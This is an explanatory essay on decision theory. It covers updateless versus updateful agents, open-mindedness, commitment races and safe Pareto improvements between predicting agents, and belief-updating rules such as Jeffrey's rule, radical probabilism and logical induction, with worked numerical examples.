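The example is less persuasive than it first seems. The agent learns nothing new about the coin after the first week, so if it was right to pay then, it is hard to say what has changed. One reader asked how this differed from a single game with higher stakes. Demski conceded that the story mainly appeals to people who already share his intuition, and thought another of his examples made the case better.

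In that example, the agent's prior assigns a probability of one half to ending up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents with an updateful policy. As with No-mega, a large enough reward makes the agent refuse to pay Omega, however certain it becomes that it is on Earth. Demski adds that such hypotheses are hard to exclude. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it will live in needs a broad prior to be able to learn, but a broad prior contains many strange worlds, which can prevent an updateless agent from acting on what it learns. A reader objected that for every world that rewards some behaviour there may be another that punishes it. Demski granted that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

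Demski therefore considers a condition he calls eventual learning. At time t the agent chooses its policy using its beliefs from an earlier time, which must keep moving forward without limit as t increases. Suppose that in week t the agent uses its beliefs from week t/2, and that it learns the result of Omega's toss in week 10. It pays in weeks 10 to 19, for a total of $1,000, and refuses from week 20. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would go on paying, because the beliefs it used would always date from before the latest toss. Demski uses the condition to show that an ordinary updateless agent can fail to learn in a way that looks like a fault, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning.

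He also sketches a justification for paying only some of the time, based on bargaining between the two branches. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. An agent that maximizes expected money pays every time and is left with nothing in the losing branch. If the branches bargain by maximizing the product of what each ends up with, paying once gives $400 × $10,500, or 4.2 million, paying twice gives 6.15 million and paying three times gives 6.1 million, so the agent pays twice. But maximizing this product is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of the two amounts, so an entirely updateless agent that valued money logarithmically would also pay twice. The calculation therefore gives a reason to avoid ruin in either branch, but no reason to learn.

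Demski's main argument is that an agent should update on what it learns about which prior is correct, even if it stays updateless about things like Omega's coin. Suppose we knew exactly what people value and could build an updateless AI to pursue it. With a very broad prior, the AI would make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in. Our own prior would be better, but nobody can write it down. Suppose we have narrowed it to two candidates and can't tell which one is ours, although the AI will be able to. If the AI gave the two equal weight forever, the result might be a catastrophe by the standards of the right one, so we would want it to find out which is right and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse.

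One reader replied that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. Without revising its prior, the agent can adopt the policy of doing the calculation and opening the envelope with the $100, or opening neither if it doesn't have time.

Demski answered with the example of an agent that doesn't know whether rainbows or puppies are valuable and thinks each equally likely. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are valuable, because puppies are harder to make. The agent will find out which is valuable before it acts.

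| Policy | If each theory of value counts only its own world | If each theory counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Make puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever is valuable in that world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to learn what is valuable and make it, as in the envelope example. The last column covers theories that Demski calls nosy neighbours, which also assign value to what happens in the world where they are false. Under these theories, the agent does best by making rainbows everywhere, even after learning that it is in the world where puppies are valuable.

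The reader wasn't sure whether it made sense to value rainbows in a world where one values puppies. Demski thinks it can make sense, but says his argument doesn't depend on this, because a broad prior will contain nonsense that an agent can hardly remove without learning. His reply therefore works against updateless agents with broad priors. Someone who could give an agent a narrow prior, free of nosy neighbours, would not need open-mindedness for this purpose.

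Soto makes the more general objection that nothing guarantees updating on "which prior I endorse" is safe, because another agent could punish this kind of updating like any other. Demski is willing to assume that such punishment is usually absent, and he points out that an agent facing many similar problems can update in some and not in others. Soto agrees, but says that in each problem the agent still has to choose between the benefits of learning and those of commitment.

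### New awareness or new evidence

Open-mindedness depends on distinguishing between becoming aware of a possibility, which changes the agent's prior, and receiving evidence, which does not. When Alice sees the predictor dare, she becomes aware of a new possibility and receives evidence at the same time.

The distinction can decide what Alice does. Suppose another driver, Beth, had thought of predictors that always dare and had given them a probability of 0.001. For Beth, always daring is worth −0.01 and yielding is worth −1, so she commits to daring. When the predictor dares, Beth has not become aware of any new possibility, so she keeps to her policy and crashes. Alice had never considered such predictors. If she now decides that p should have been 0.5, she yields and loses only 1, so she does better than Beth even though Beth thought harder in advance.

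It may also be unclear which of them a real agent resembles. One could argue either way about whether someone who has met stubborn people, but has never thought about stubborn predictors, has conceived of the possibility. If Alice had started with a catch-all, as de Canson recommends, she would have given some probability to "a predictor unlike any I have thought of". She could then describe her discovery either as a new possibility or as a new division of an old one, and the definition of open-mindedness has to specify whether both count.

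The gap between Alice and Beth would disappear if Beth could also revise her prior when she decides that 0.001 was a bad estimate. Macé, Clifton and Kollin would like to extend their account to let agents revisit commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. But few things would prompt Beth to question her estimate as strongly as a predictor that has just dared, and if she lets that influence her, she is updating on it.

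Soto therefore thinks that an open-minded agent still has to choose between learning and commitment. In his view, an agent that decides which discoveries may change its prior is deciding how updateless to be, much as it would by choosing a place in the lattice of facts. An agent that counts nothing as a discovery is closed-minded, but one that counts everything as a discovery is not necessarily updateful. It can treat the report "heads" as a discovery, still decide that the prior for heads should have been one half, and pay Omega. Its actions change only if the discovery also changes its view of what the prior should have been.

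That view is easiest to change for logical facts. An agent that has calculated Omega's digit has to decide whether its prior should have treated the digit as uncertain or matched a better calculator's prior. Open-mindedness doesn't settle this, and Macé, Clifton and Kollin set logical uncertainty aside as a separate problem. A defender can fairly say that any theory that needs a prior over logical facts has the same gap.

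In the discussion of Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a defender of open-mindedness argued that if an agent knows of specific, weighty enough reasons why staying open-minded might harm it, stopping can itself be the open-minded choice. If it knows of none, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that harm is more likely than benefit, so the agent may as well stay open-minded. This is a reasonable default, but it would not have helped Alice against a bluffing predictor, since she learned of the danger from the move that exploited her. In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto discusses the opposite mistake, which is committing permanently. He grants that a prior can take account of its own gaps, and that this helps. But every prior has limits, and he thinks they are reached long before the agent knows enough to commit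 itself forever.

### The prior the agent should have had

Alice also needs a value for p. Reverse Bayesianism allows any value, because she had only one hypothesis about the predictor and so has no old ratio to preserve. Macé, Clifton and Kollin treat the method of setting priors as an input to their theory. They mention the principle of indifference, which gives every hypothesis equal probability, only as an unrealistic illustration. With two sorts of predictor, it makes p equal to 1/2. But if Alice distinguishes eleven sorts of normal predictor, p becomes 1/12. Always daring is then worth about −0.83, which is better than −1, so she dares. If she distinguishes only seven, p is 1/8 and she yields.

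They also suggest the more realistic method of asking where predictors come from. Alice might consider what evolutionary processes shape her opponents' reasoning and how often these would produce an opponent that always dares. She can investigate this, but her findings would also be information, and she would be gathering it after the predictor had made its move.

Alice also has to avoid counting the predictor's move twice. She thought of predictors that always dare because she saw one dare, and they probably seem more common to her now than they would have an hour earlier. De Heide's remedy would be to give the new hypothesis no credit for the observation that prompted it, and to use the probability Alice would have given it before she saw anything. But she hadn't thought of it then, so she has to imagine an earlier Alice who had, and decide how much else that Alice would have known.

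## How other agents make the choice matter

In Alice's game, the predictor could foresee her response, but she couldn't foresee its move. When two agents can each predict the other to some extent, each has to decide what to respond to while the other does the same. Each agent's decision then affects how the other treats it, as well as how well informed it is.

### Chicken between two agents that predict each other

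Suppose Alice plays Chicken against Ben. The payoffs below, with Alice's first, come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*.

| | Ben swerves | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Alice dares | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If Alice knows that Ben will dare, she does best to swerve and get 0. If she knows that he will swerve, she does best to dare and get 5. If she always responds to his move this way, she never crashes, but Ben can take advantage of this by committing to dare. She finds out and swerves, and he gets 5. If she instead commits to dare whatever he does, and Ben is the one who responds, he does best to swerve, but if both commit to dare, they crash.

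Two agents that both wait to respond have no obvious outcome. Suppose one of them happens to settle on daring first, with equal chances, so that each gets 2.5 on average. The choice between responding and committing to dare then has these payoffs:

| | Ben responds | Ben commits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice responds | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 5 |
| Alice commits | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

This is another game of Chicken. By choosing whether to respond to each other, the drivers have only moved the question of who yields to an earlier stage. If Alice thinks Ben will commit with probability c, then committing is worth 5 − 15c to her and responding is worth 2.5 − 2.5c, so she should commit if c is less than 1/5.

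### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents in this position will rush to make binding commitments. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control those who commit later.

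Whether an agent is "first" depends on what it knows about the others' commitments, not on when the agents commit. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and gives way to the commitments it knows about at the time. If Ben bound himself last year but Alice has neither heard of it nor worked it out, she can still commit as though she were first. If she can already infer that he will bind himself tomorrow, she is second.

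Alice can therefore lose the race by thinking. She might discover Ben's commitment by imagining roughly how he reasons or, as Soto points out, just by considering the incentives anyone in his position would have. Once she knows about it, her best option is to swerve, and she may wish she had committed before finding out.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected value, because the theorem holds as long as Ben is equally likely to commit whether or not Alice finds out what he has done before she chooses. Suppose she thinks that probability is 0.1. Committing immediately is then worth 3.5 to her. If she finds out first, she swerves if he has committed and commits if he hasn't, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But if Ben can tell that she finds out first, he has more reason to commit. If his probability of committing rises to x, finding out first is worth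 5(1 − x), which is better than 3.5 only if x is below 0.3. Finding out first is therefore worse for Alice than committing immediately only if others can detect that she does it and react strongly enough.

Demski describes updateless agents as competing in much the same way. Such an agent wants to choose its policy before it observes anything, so that other agents have to react to it. But it also wants to know how they will react, and it has to work this out without updating on the answer. When two of these agents meet, each tries to decide before the other, so both decide on as little information as possible. Demski adds that choosing a policy is harder than choosing a single action, so the agents have given themselves a harder problem and less time to solve it.

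Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who see the crash coming would commit too early. They would all be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Each agent weighs this gain against the benefits of learning, but still commits when it is less wise than it would later have become.

Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, which makes drastic commitments easier to adopt and to prove, and that concern for its reputation might restrain it less. He also notes that people do fight, especially where no authority governs them. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he had no way to bind himself.

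These arguments show why an agent might want to hurry, but not how often agents would end up in a disastrous race. Kokotajlo wasn't certain the problem was big.

### Whether different priors lead to a crash

Soto argues that updatelessness can't prevent such races, because agents with different priors will choose to respond to different things, and their choices may be incompatible. An agent that expects others to be timid will commit to being aggressive. If enough agents expect this, they end up in conflict, although each did what looked best by its own prior.

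However, the agents crash because each underestimates how likely the other is to commit, and a difference between their priors is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. If Alice assigns a probability of 0.1 to Ben committing and Ben assigns 0.5 to Alice committing, she commits and he responds, so Ben does badly but they don't crash. If both assign 0.1, their priors match and they crash.

If both had accurate beliefs and neither had any advantage, each would commit with a probability of 1/5. Committing and responding would be worth the same, and they would crash only once in 25 encounters on average. A large population could reach this state by trial and error, because committing does better than responding when fewer than a fifth of agents commit, and worse when more do. But this requires many encounters, and the agents have to survive the crashes. An agent that fixes its policy before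 meeting anyone can't learn from experience how many others commit.

A shared prior would help agents form accurate beliefs about one another, but Demski doubts that we can assume one. We can reasonably assume that a single agent has the same prior as the future selves it plans for. But when several agents each set aside what they know, nothing guarantees that they will all arrive at the same state of ignorance.

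Differences matter more directly when agents bind themselves to what they consider fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to resisting and punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

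For example, suppose two farmers have to divide ten equally good fields and get nothing if they fail to agree. One can farm all ten, but the other can farm only five. The Nash solution gives them five fields each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 6⅔ and 3⅓, which is two thirds of what each could use. If the larger farmer has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the smaller one to the Nash solution, they demand 11⅔ fields between them, and each thinks the other is the bully. If each had committed to the other solution, their demands would have added up to only 8⅓. They therefore conflict only when each favours the solution that gives it more, but agents may well do that.

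A common reply is that highly capable agents will find ways to coordinate. Soto answers that greater ability makes it easier to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of yourself. When both sides of a negotiation become more capable, they get better at reaching agreement, but also at getting slightly more than their share. He accepts that the first ability might grow faster than the second, but considers this a further assumption.

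*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally made the more specific argument that an agent could avoid another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and scaled the argument back. The remaining claim is that if both sides do race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed method can stop the small overlap from causing a disaster.

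Soto thinks that most deliberation is probably safe. Much of the danger would disappear if agents recognized this before getting caught in a race, but this too is an expectation about what kinds of agents will exist. The calculation with x shows when thinking is safe, but nobody has measured x for any real pair of agents.

### Commitments that others can read

A commitment changes an opponent's behaviour only if the opponent knows about it. If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Ben doesn't notice, he will act as he would have anyway. It is often hard for people to prove that they won't back down, but it might be easier for programs, because one program can read another's code.

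Researchers study this possibility with program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Such programs can make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they both cooperate and neither can gain by switching to another program.

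Agents that can read each other's code still have to settle which of them yields. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show this with an example in which two people's AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. The people meet only if the assistants choose the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

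The first person might believe that the second has probably submitted a program that chooses slot 2 unless the other program's code reads "always slot 1". Submitting "always slot 1" would exploit such a program. If d is the probability that the second person has instead submitted "always slot 2", insisting on slot 1 is worth 3(1 − d) and accepting slot 2 is worth 1, so insisting is better whenever d is below 2/3. If both people reason like this, the meeting never happens, even though their programs read each other perfectly. The players had to choose their programs before either program could read the other, so they could only rely on their beliefs about what the other would submit.

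One possible way to remove the incentive to commit, suggested by a reader of Soto's work, is to sometimes dare against an opponent who has committed to daring. If Alice does this with probability r, Ben gets 5 − 15r on average by committing. When r is above 1/6, this is less than the 2.5 he would average by responding, so he has no reason to commit if he knows her policy. But the policy deters only opponents who learn of it before they commit. If Ben has already committed without knowing it, then even with r just above 1/6 Alice loses about 1.7 on average, when she could have swerved and got 0.

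Alternatively, the drivers could agree that no commitment takes effect until some time after it is announced. Each could then see the other's announcement in time to withdraw. That would prevent crashes caused by ignorance, but each driver would want the other to withdraw, so a new race could begin.

### Reducing the damage without settling who yields

Agents can also make the clash less harmful instead of trying to prevent it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have done. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea developed from a 2016 proposal by Caspar Oesterheld. Under that proposal, an agent would adopt an extra goal that it didn't otherwise care about, so that others would threaten that goal instead of what it really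 valued.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version for the Chicken payoffs above, in which two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each country can dare by sending its navy or swerve by merely announcing a claim. The countries first play a token game, in which each writes its move on a slip of paper and they reveal the slips together. They have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each combination of slips. In some of these outcomes, both countries claim the whole seaway, which can produce more total value but which neither would do alone.

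| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First swerves, second dares | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both dare | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the case where both dare, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can produce with an even chance of 2 or −10. Because the differences between payoffs keep the same proportions, a player who maximizes expected payoff will dare in either game if the chance that the other dares is below 3/13. Whoever would have yielded still yields, but gets 2 instead of 0. If both dare, each loses 4 instead of 10. The countries can make these gains without agreeing on who should win.

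The guarantee assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires them to keep their promises, which a court or concern for reputation might enforce, since an outsider can check afterwards whether they did. Finding an improvement can also be hard. When lotteries are allowed, a computer can efficiently determine whether a suitable token game exists. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the question is NP-complete when players can only promise not to take certain actions, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every large game.

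DiGiovanni and colleagues construct improvements for programs that read each other's code. Each player puts an ordinary program inside one that can renegotiate. The outer program checks whether the other player's program can renegotiate too, works out what would happen if both ordinary programs ran, and looks for a better outcome that both players accept. If it finds none, it runs the ordinary program. The two assistants that insisted on different slots could settle on slot 3 this way. A player who is certain that others won't punish willingness to renegotiate expects to lose nothing by being willing.

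The players might still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and the outcome is chosen from those in both sets. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. A player can safely offer to raise the other to that minimum, because the other would get at least as much by conceding completely, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder. If both make such offers, both get at least their minimum, which is 1 each in the scheduling game and 0 each in Alice and Ben's game.

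This result holds for agents with mistaken beliefs about each other, so it does not require a shared prior. But it assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that each player is certain the other won't punish these offers. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that nothing above the minimum can be guaranteed in general.

A guarantee of this kind can also make agents more aggressive. If Alice expects renegotiation to make a crash worth 0 to her instead of −10, daring is never worse for her than swerving, and it is better whenever Ben swerves, so she will choose an ordinary program that dares. If Ben does the same, both may end up with 0, though they might have swerved and got 2 each if a crash were still worth −10. The token game avoids this by raising the payoff for yielding as well as for crashing. Comparing the two approaches requires asking how agents would behave if they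 knew beforehand that the improvement was available.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a February workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, and a research agenda published in April. Timing also matters, because if Alice has irrevocably bound herself to dare and to ignore every offer, she can't join a token game or renegotiate when she later learns that these options exist.

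## Rules that do not require the evidence to be listed beforehand

If Alice has irrevocably committed herself, she can't use an option she discovers later. An agent could avoid this mistake by never fixing in advance what it will treat as evidence or how it will respond. Some theories of belief require much less than a complete updating rule, and some decision theorists defend agents that act on whatever they currently believe. An agent that follows either approach doesn't have to list the possible evidence beforehand, but it may still have to choose what to condition on at some other point.

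### Jeffrey's rule

Conditionalization raises the probability of the evidence to 1 and never lowers it again. Richard Jeffrey thought that experience rarely justifies such certainty. In a chapter of *The Logic of Decision* called "Probability Kinematics", he gave a rule for experiences that change an agent's opinions without making it certain of anything.

His example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. As Weisberg tells it in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, the cloth looks red but might be green or blue, and you want to know whether it is your sock or your roommate's. Let the possible colours be E₁, E₂ and E₃, and let qᵢ be the probability you give to each after looking. Then the new probability of any claim A is

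P_new(A) = Σᵢ P_old(A | Eᵢ) · qᵢ

Suppose, using invented figures, that you begin by thinking all three colours equally likely. The probability that the cloth is your sock is 0.9 if it is red, 0.5 if it is green and 0.1 if it is blue, so the overall probability is 0.5. If the glance leaves you with probabilities of 0.7 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue, the probability that the sock is yours rises to 0.63 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.74. If you had become certain that the cloth was red, the rule would have given 0.9, the same as conditionalization.

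The rule assumes that the glance changes your beliefs about the colour but not about how colour bears on ownership, so each P_old(A | Eᵢ) stays the same. Jeffrey showed in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that ordinary conditionalization also needs this condition, called rigidity. Conditioning on E is right exactly when you now fully believe E and your probability for every other proposition given E hasn't changed.

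Rigidity can hold for one partition and fail for another. If you sort the colours only into "red" and "not red", your initial probability that the sock is yours, given that it isn't red, is 0.3. The rule then gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 instead of 0.74. The coarser partition gives the wrong answer because the glance also made green twice as likely as blue, which raises that probability from 0.3 to about 0.37.

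A more common objection is that the theory doesn't explain where the qᵢ come from. If the glance had left you with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that the sock is yours would be 0.62, and nothing in the rule favours one set of figures over the other. Weisberg considers the rule nearly vacuous unless something restricts its inputs, because an agent that can choose any partition and any numbers can move from its old beliefs to almost any new ones. Conditionalization has a milder version of this gap, since it doesn't specify when a proposition counts as new evidence.

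In 1978 Hartry Field proposed a rule for turning experiences into inputs for Jeffrey's rule. In effect, an experience of a given kind always multiplies the odds by the same factor. If that factor is 4 and you start with even odds that the cloth is red, one glance raises the odds to 4 to 1. Ten identical glances in the same dim light raise them to more than a million to 1, although you learn almost nothing after the first. Garber made this objection in 1980. Wagner later proved that only Field's proposal makes the order of experiences irrelevant under Jeffrey's rule, so anyone who rejects it has to accept that order can matter.

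Christensen raised a different worry, that the force of an experience depends on background assumptions. Suppose the candle might have a red glass shade, and you think the shade has nothing to do with the colour of the cloth. If you apply Jeffrey's rule to the three colours, the shade and the colour are still independent afterwards, so learning that the shade is red leaves your probability that the cloth is red at 0.7, although you should now trust the glance much less. You could avoid this by starting with six possibilities, one for each combination of colour and shade. But then, although you don't need to list everything you might learn for certain, you do need to have thought of the shade, and anything else that might later discredit what you saw, by the time you looked.

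A still more general rule, Infomin, covers reports like the one Judy Benjamin received, which give a conditional probability instead of new probabilities for a partition. The agent works out which sets of beliefs its experience permits and adopts the one closest to its old beliefs, by a particular measure of distance. Other measures can give different answers. Weisberg also points out that Infomin doesn't specify which beliefs an experience permits either.

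### Beliefs with constraints but no fixed rule

Richard Bradley explains in *The kinematics of belief and desire* that Jeffrey treated belief change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as the output of a mechanism. This attitude leads to radical probabilism, which, according to LessWrong's *Radical Probabilism*, differs from other forms of Bayesianism mainly by rejecting the strong connection between conditional probability and updating. Brian Skyrms is another leading defender of the view, and Demski published a long account of it in August 2020.

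A radical probabilist has constraints on how beliefs may change but no formula for changing them. The best-known constraint is that today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's:

P_today(A) = Σₓ x · P_today(P_tomorrow(A) = x)

If you give the sock a probability of 0.5 today but know that you will give it 0.74 tomorrow whatever happens, a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit of 24 cents from you. Today he buys from you, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sock is yours, and tomorrow he sells it back to you for 74 cents. Art broke this constraint when he could foresee that either answer from the guard would raise his probability of execution.

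The constraint still permits some strange changes. You could toss a coin and move to 0.74 on heads and 0.26 on tails, though the coin has nothing to do with the sock. A stronger version forbids this by requiring that today's probability, conditional on tomorrow's being x, also be x. But it is wrong for some changes of mind that an agent can foresee. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight, and to feel sure of driving home safely, shouldn't adopt that confidence now. So the constraints apply only to changes that the agent regards as learning. The agent doesn't have to list what it might learn, but it must distinguish the changes of mind it trusts from those it doesn't.

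This kind of consistency also doesn't ensure that an agent learns anything. In the earlier example of a fair coin, an agent that considered only biases of 2/3 and 1/3 kept becoming certain of one and then the other. Its probability for each bias always equalled the expected value of its next probability, and it was always sure that it would eventually settle on one bias. Demski therefore also asks that beliefs converge and be calibrated, which means that claims the agent gives a probability of 70 per cent come true about 70 per cent of the time. An agent could meet these conditions by noticing that its opinion keeps swinging and moving its forecast towards one half, even if it had never considered the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

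Such a move can always be described afterwards as a response to evidence, as long as it raises no probability from zero. In the sock example, moving from equal probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is the same as conditionalizing on an event that was seven times as likely if the cloth was red as if it was blue, and twice as likely if it was green as if it was blue. The agent doesn't need a name or a prior probability for this event. This shows that some evidence would justify the change, but the agent may not have had any such evidence.

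Demski presents the disagreement as an imagined conversation between Jeffrey and a "dogmatic" probabilist. The dogmatist proposes that an artificial agent should treat the message from its camera as certain and infer what the camera was pointing at. Jeffrey answers that an agent with logical uncertainty can't cleanly separate its observations from its other thoughts. He adds that a teacher may want to give it uncertain evidence about abstract matters, such as how to think. The dogmatist replies that the system still has a boundary where something turns inputs into evidence, certain or not. Jeffrey agrees, and objects only to representing that boundary inside the agent as a special class of propositions. Under radical probabilism, then, a designer chooses what the agent updates on by building the mechanism that changes its beliefs, rather than by marking certain beliefs as evidence.

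### The logical induction criterion

Convergence and calibration describe where beliefs should end up, but a theory that gives no rule for updating also needs a way to judge how they change along the way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a test for beliefs about mathematics. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A sequence of daily prices is a logical inductor if no trader who computes its trades in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. Polynomial time means that the computation required grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

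For example, suppose a reasoner always prices a share in "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 20 cents. A trader can sell it one share for each digit. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader pays out 10 cents a share on average and keeps the other 10 cents. The trader's profits grow without limit, so the reasoner fails the test. If no efficient method predicts distant digits better, the reasoner has to bring its prices for them close to 10 cents to pass. The criterion doesn't specify what the reasoner should observe or calculate to do this.

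Many other properties follow from this test. In the limit, a logical inductor's beliefs are logically consistent. It learns patterns in mathematics, such as that a certain program's outputs always fall in a certain range, before it can prove the individual cases. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes the test, so a computer could in principle run a logical inductor.

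These guarantees hold only in the long run. If the reasoner charges 20 cents for each of the first million digits and 10 cents from then on, the trader makes about $100,000 and then stops making money. Because the profit is limited, the reasoner still meets the criterion. Replacing a logical inductor's beliefs with nonsense on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. An agent that has to decide on a particular day therefore has no guarantee about the beliefs it will use. In the pi game, the criterion permits the agent to give an even digit a probability of 1/2 on the day it decides, which favours paying, or 1/20, which favours refusing.

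Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that its guarantees arrive slowly or only in the limit. They also say that it doesn't make decisions, since it doesn't "think about what to think about". The designer has to choose a separate process that supplies it with theorems in some order. The order has little effect on the guarantees in the long run, but it may determine whether the algorithm has worked out Omega's digit by the time the agent needs a policy.

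### Choosing by current beliefs

A fully updateful agent chooses each action using its current beliefs, whether they came from a forecast, a proof or Jeffrey's rule. It doesn't need a list of possible evidence because it never has to plan its responses in advance. In counterfactual mugging, it refuses to pay, and so gives up the $450 in expected value that a policy of paying had before the coin toss.

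An updateful agent has the advantage that it stops acting on a mistaken prior once it has corrected it. Suppose an agent starts out 99 per cent sure that it will find itself in a country whose ruler pays $1,000 to anyone who would have burned $100 if they lived abroad. It then learns that it lives abroad. Under its prior, burning the money when abroad has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $989. An updateless agent therefore burns $100, however certain it becomes that no such ruler exists, whereas an updateful agent keeps the money.

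An updateful agent that knows it will update can predict its later choices and plan around them, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. A naive planner who hears of Omega's game before the toss plans to pay, expects to gain $450, and then refuses when the coin lands heads. A sophisticated planner reasons backwards. It sees that it would refuse on heads and that Omega will foresee this, so the plan to pay isn't available and the game is worth nothing to it. It would therefore pay any price under $450 for a contract that made refusing too expensive. An updateless agent gets the same result without a contract.

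A sophisticated planner may also pay to have fewer options. In the card game, Alice shows Bob a low card whenever she has one, and she expects to lose 50 cents. If a rule stopped her from showing her cards, she would expect to lose only 25 cents, so she would pay up to 25 cents for the rule. She doesn't have to specify what she will update on, but she has to predict what her later self will know and do. This is easy in a game with two cards but much harder for an embedded agent whose later self will have thought for longer, since predicting the result of that thinking may require doing it now.

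The updateful agent may not be making a mistake when it refuses Omega. *Coherent Care* credits Daniel Herrmann, from conversations, with the view that updateful and updateless theories answer different questions. Causal and evidential decision theory evaluate actions, while updateless decision theory evaluates policies. Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the small one even if the agent sees that the large one is empty. An agent that sees an empty large box gets $1,000 more by taking the small box. But the best policy is to leave it, because an agent with that policy will find the large box full. If these are answers to different questions, they don't conflict, and an updateful agent need not ask what it would have done had things been different.

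*Coherent Care* argues against this reconciliation, mainly on naturalist grounds. An agent looking at an empty box must choose a single action, and knowing that there are two questions doesn't help it decide which answer to act on. Choosing a policy is also something a physical agent does at a particular time and with particular beliefs. We can therefore treat the question about policies as a question about the act of adopting one, and ask which beliefs should guide that act.

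Another way to keep both answers is to say that the updateful theory is correct about decisions, but an agent may have a separate reason to honour what its earlier self would have wanted. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this reason as something like "cooperating with your past self", and claims that this framing makes the same recommendations less counterintuitive. Even if that is right, the agent still has to decide which past self to cooperate with. If it picks the self that expected the generous ruler, it burns the $100.

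### Son of EDT

Son of EDT, the agent that Wyeth prefers in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, treats adopting a policy as an action and chooses the policy using everything it currently knows. Whether it pays Omega depends on what it knows when it commits, not on when the coin lands. If Omega has tossed the coin but hasn't announced the result, the agent still thinks heads and tails equally likely, so a commitment to pay is worth $450. If Omega has announced heads, the commitment is worth −$100. If Omega will play ten separate games and the agent first thinks of committing after hearing three results, it can expect $3,150 instead of $4,500.

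Son of EDT does better than an updateless agent when the prior was wrong and the agent learned this before committing. Suppose the agent's prior strongly favoured No-mega, as before, but it then learns that Omega is real and No-mega isn't, and hears about the game before the toss. The table gives the value of each kind of agent's behaviour, calculated before the toss by someone who knows these facts.

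| Agent | Hears of the game only after heads | Hears of it before the toss | Hears of it before the toss, after correcting a prior that favoured No-mega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful, with no way to bind itself | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Son of EDT | $0 | $450 | $450 |
| Updateless | $450 | $450 | $0 |

The last column would be different if Son of EDT had committed itself while it still believed in No-mega. It would have bound itself to refuse, and the correction would have come too late. Son of EDT therefore needs no list of evidence, but the outcome depends on which discoveries it makes before each commitment. When those discoveries are results of its own reasoning, such as the digit in the pi game, the outcome depends on the order in which it happens to think about things.

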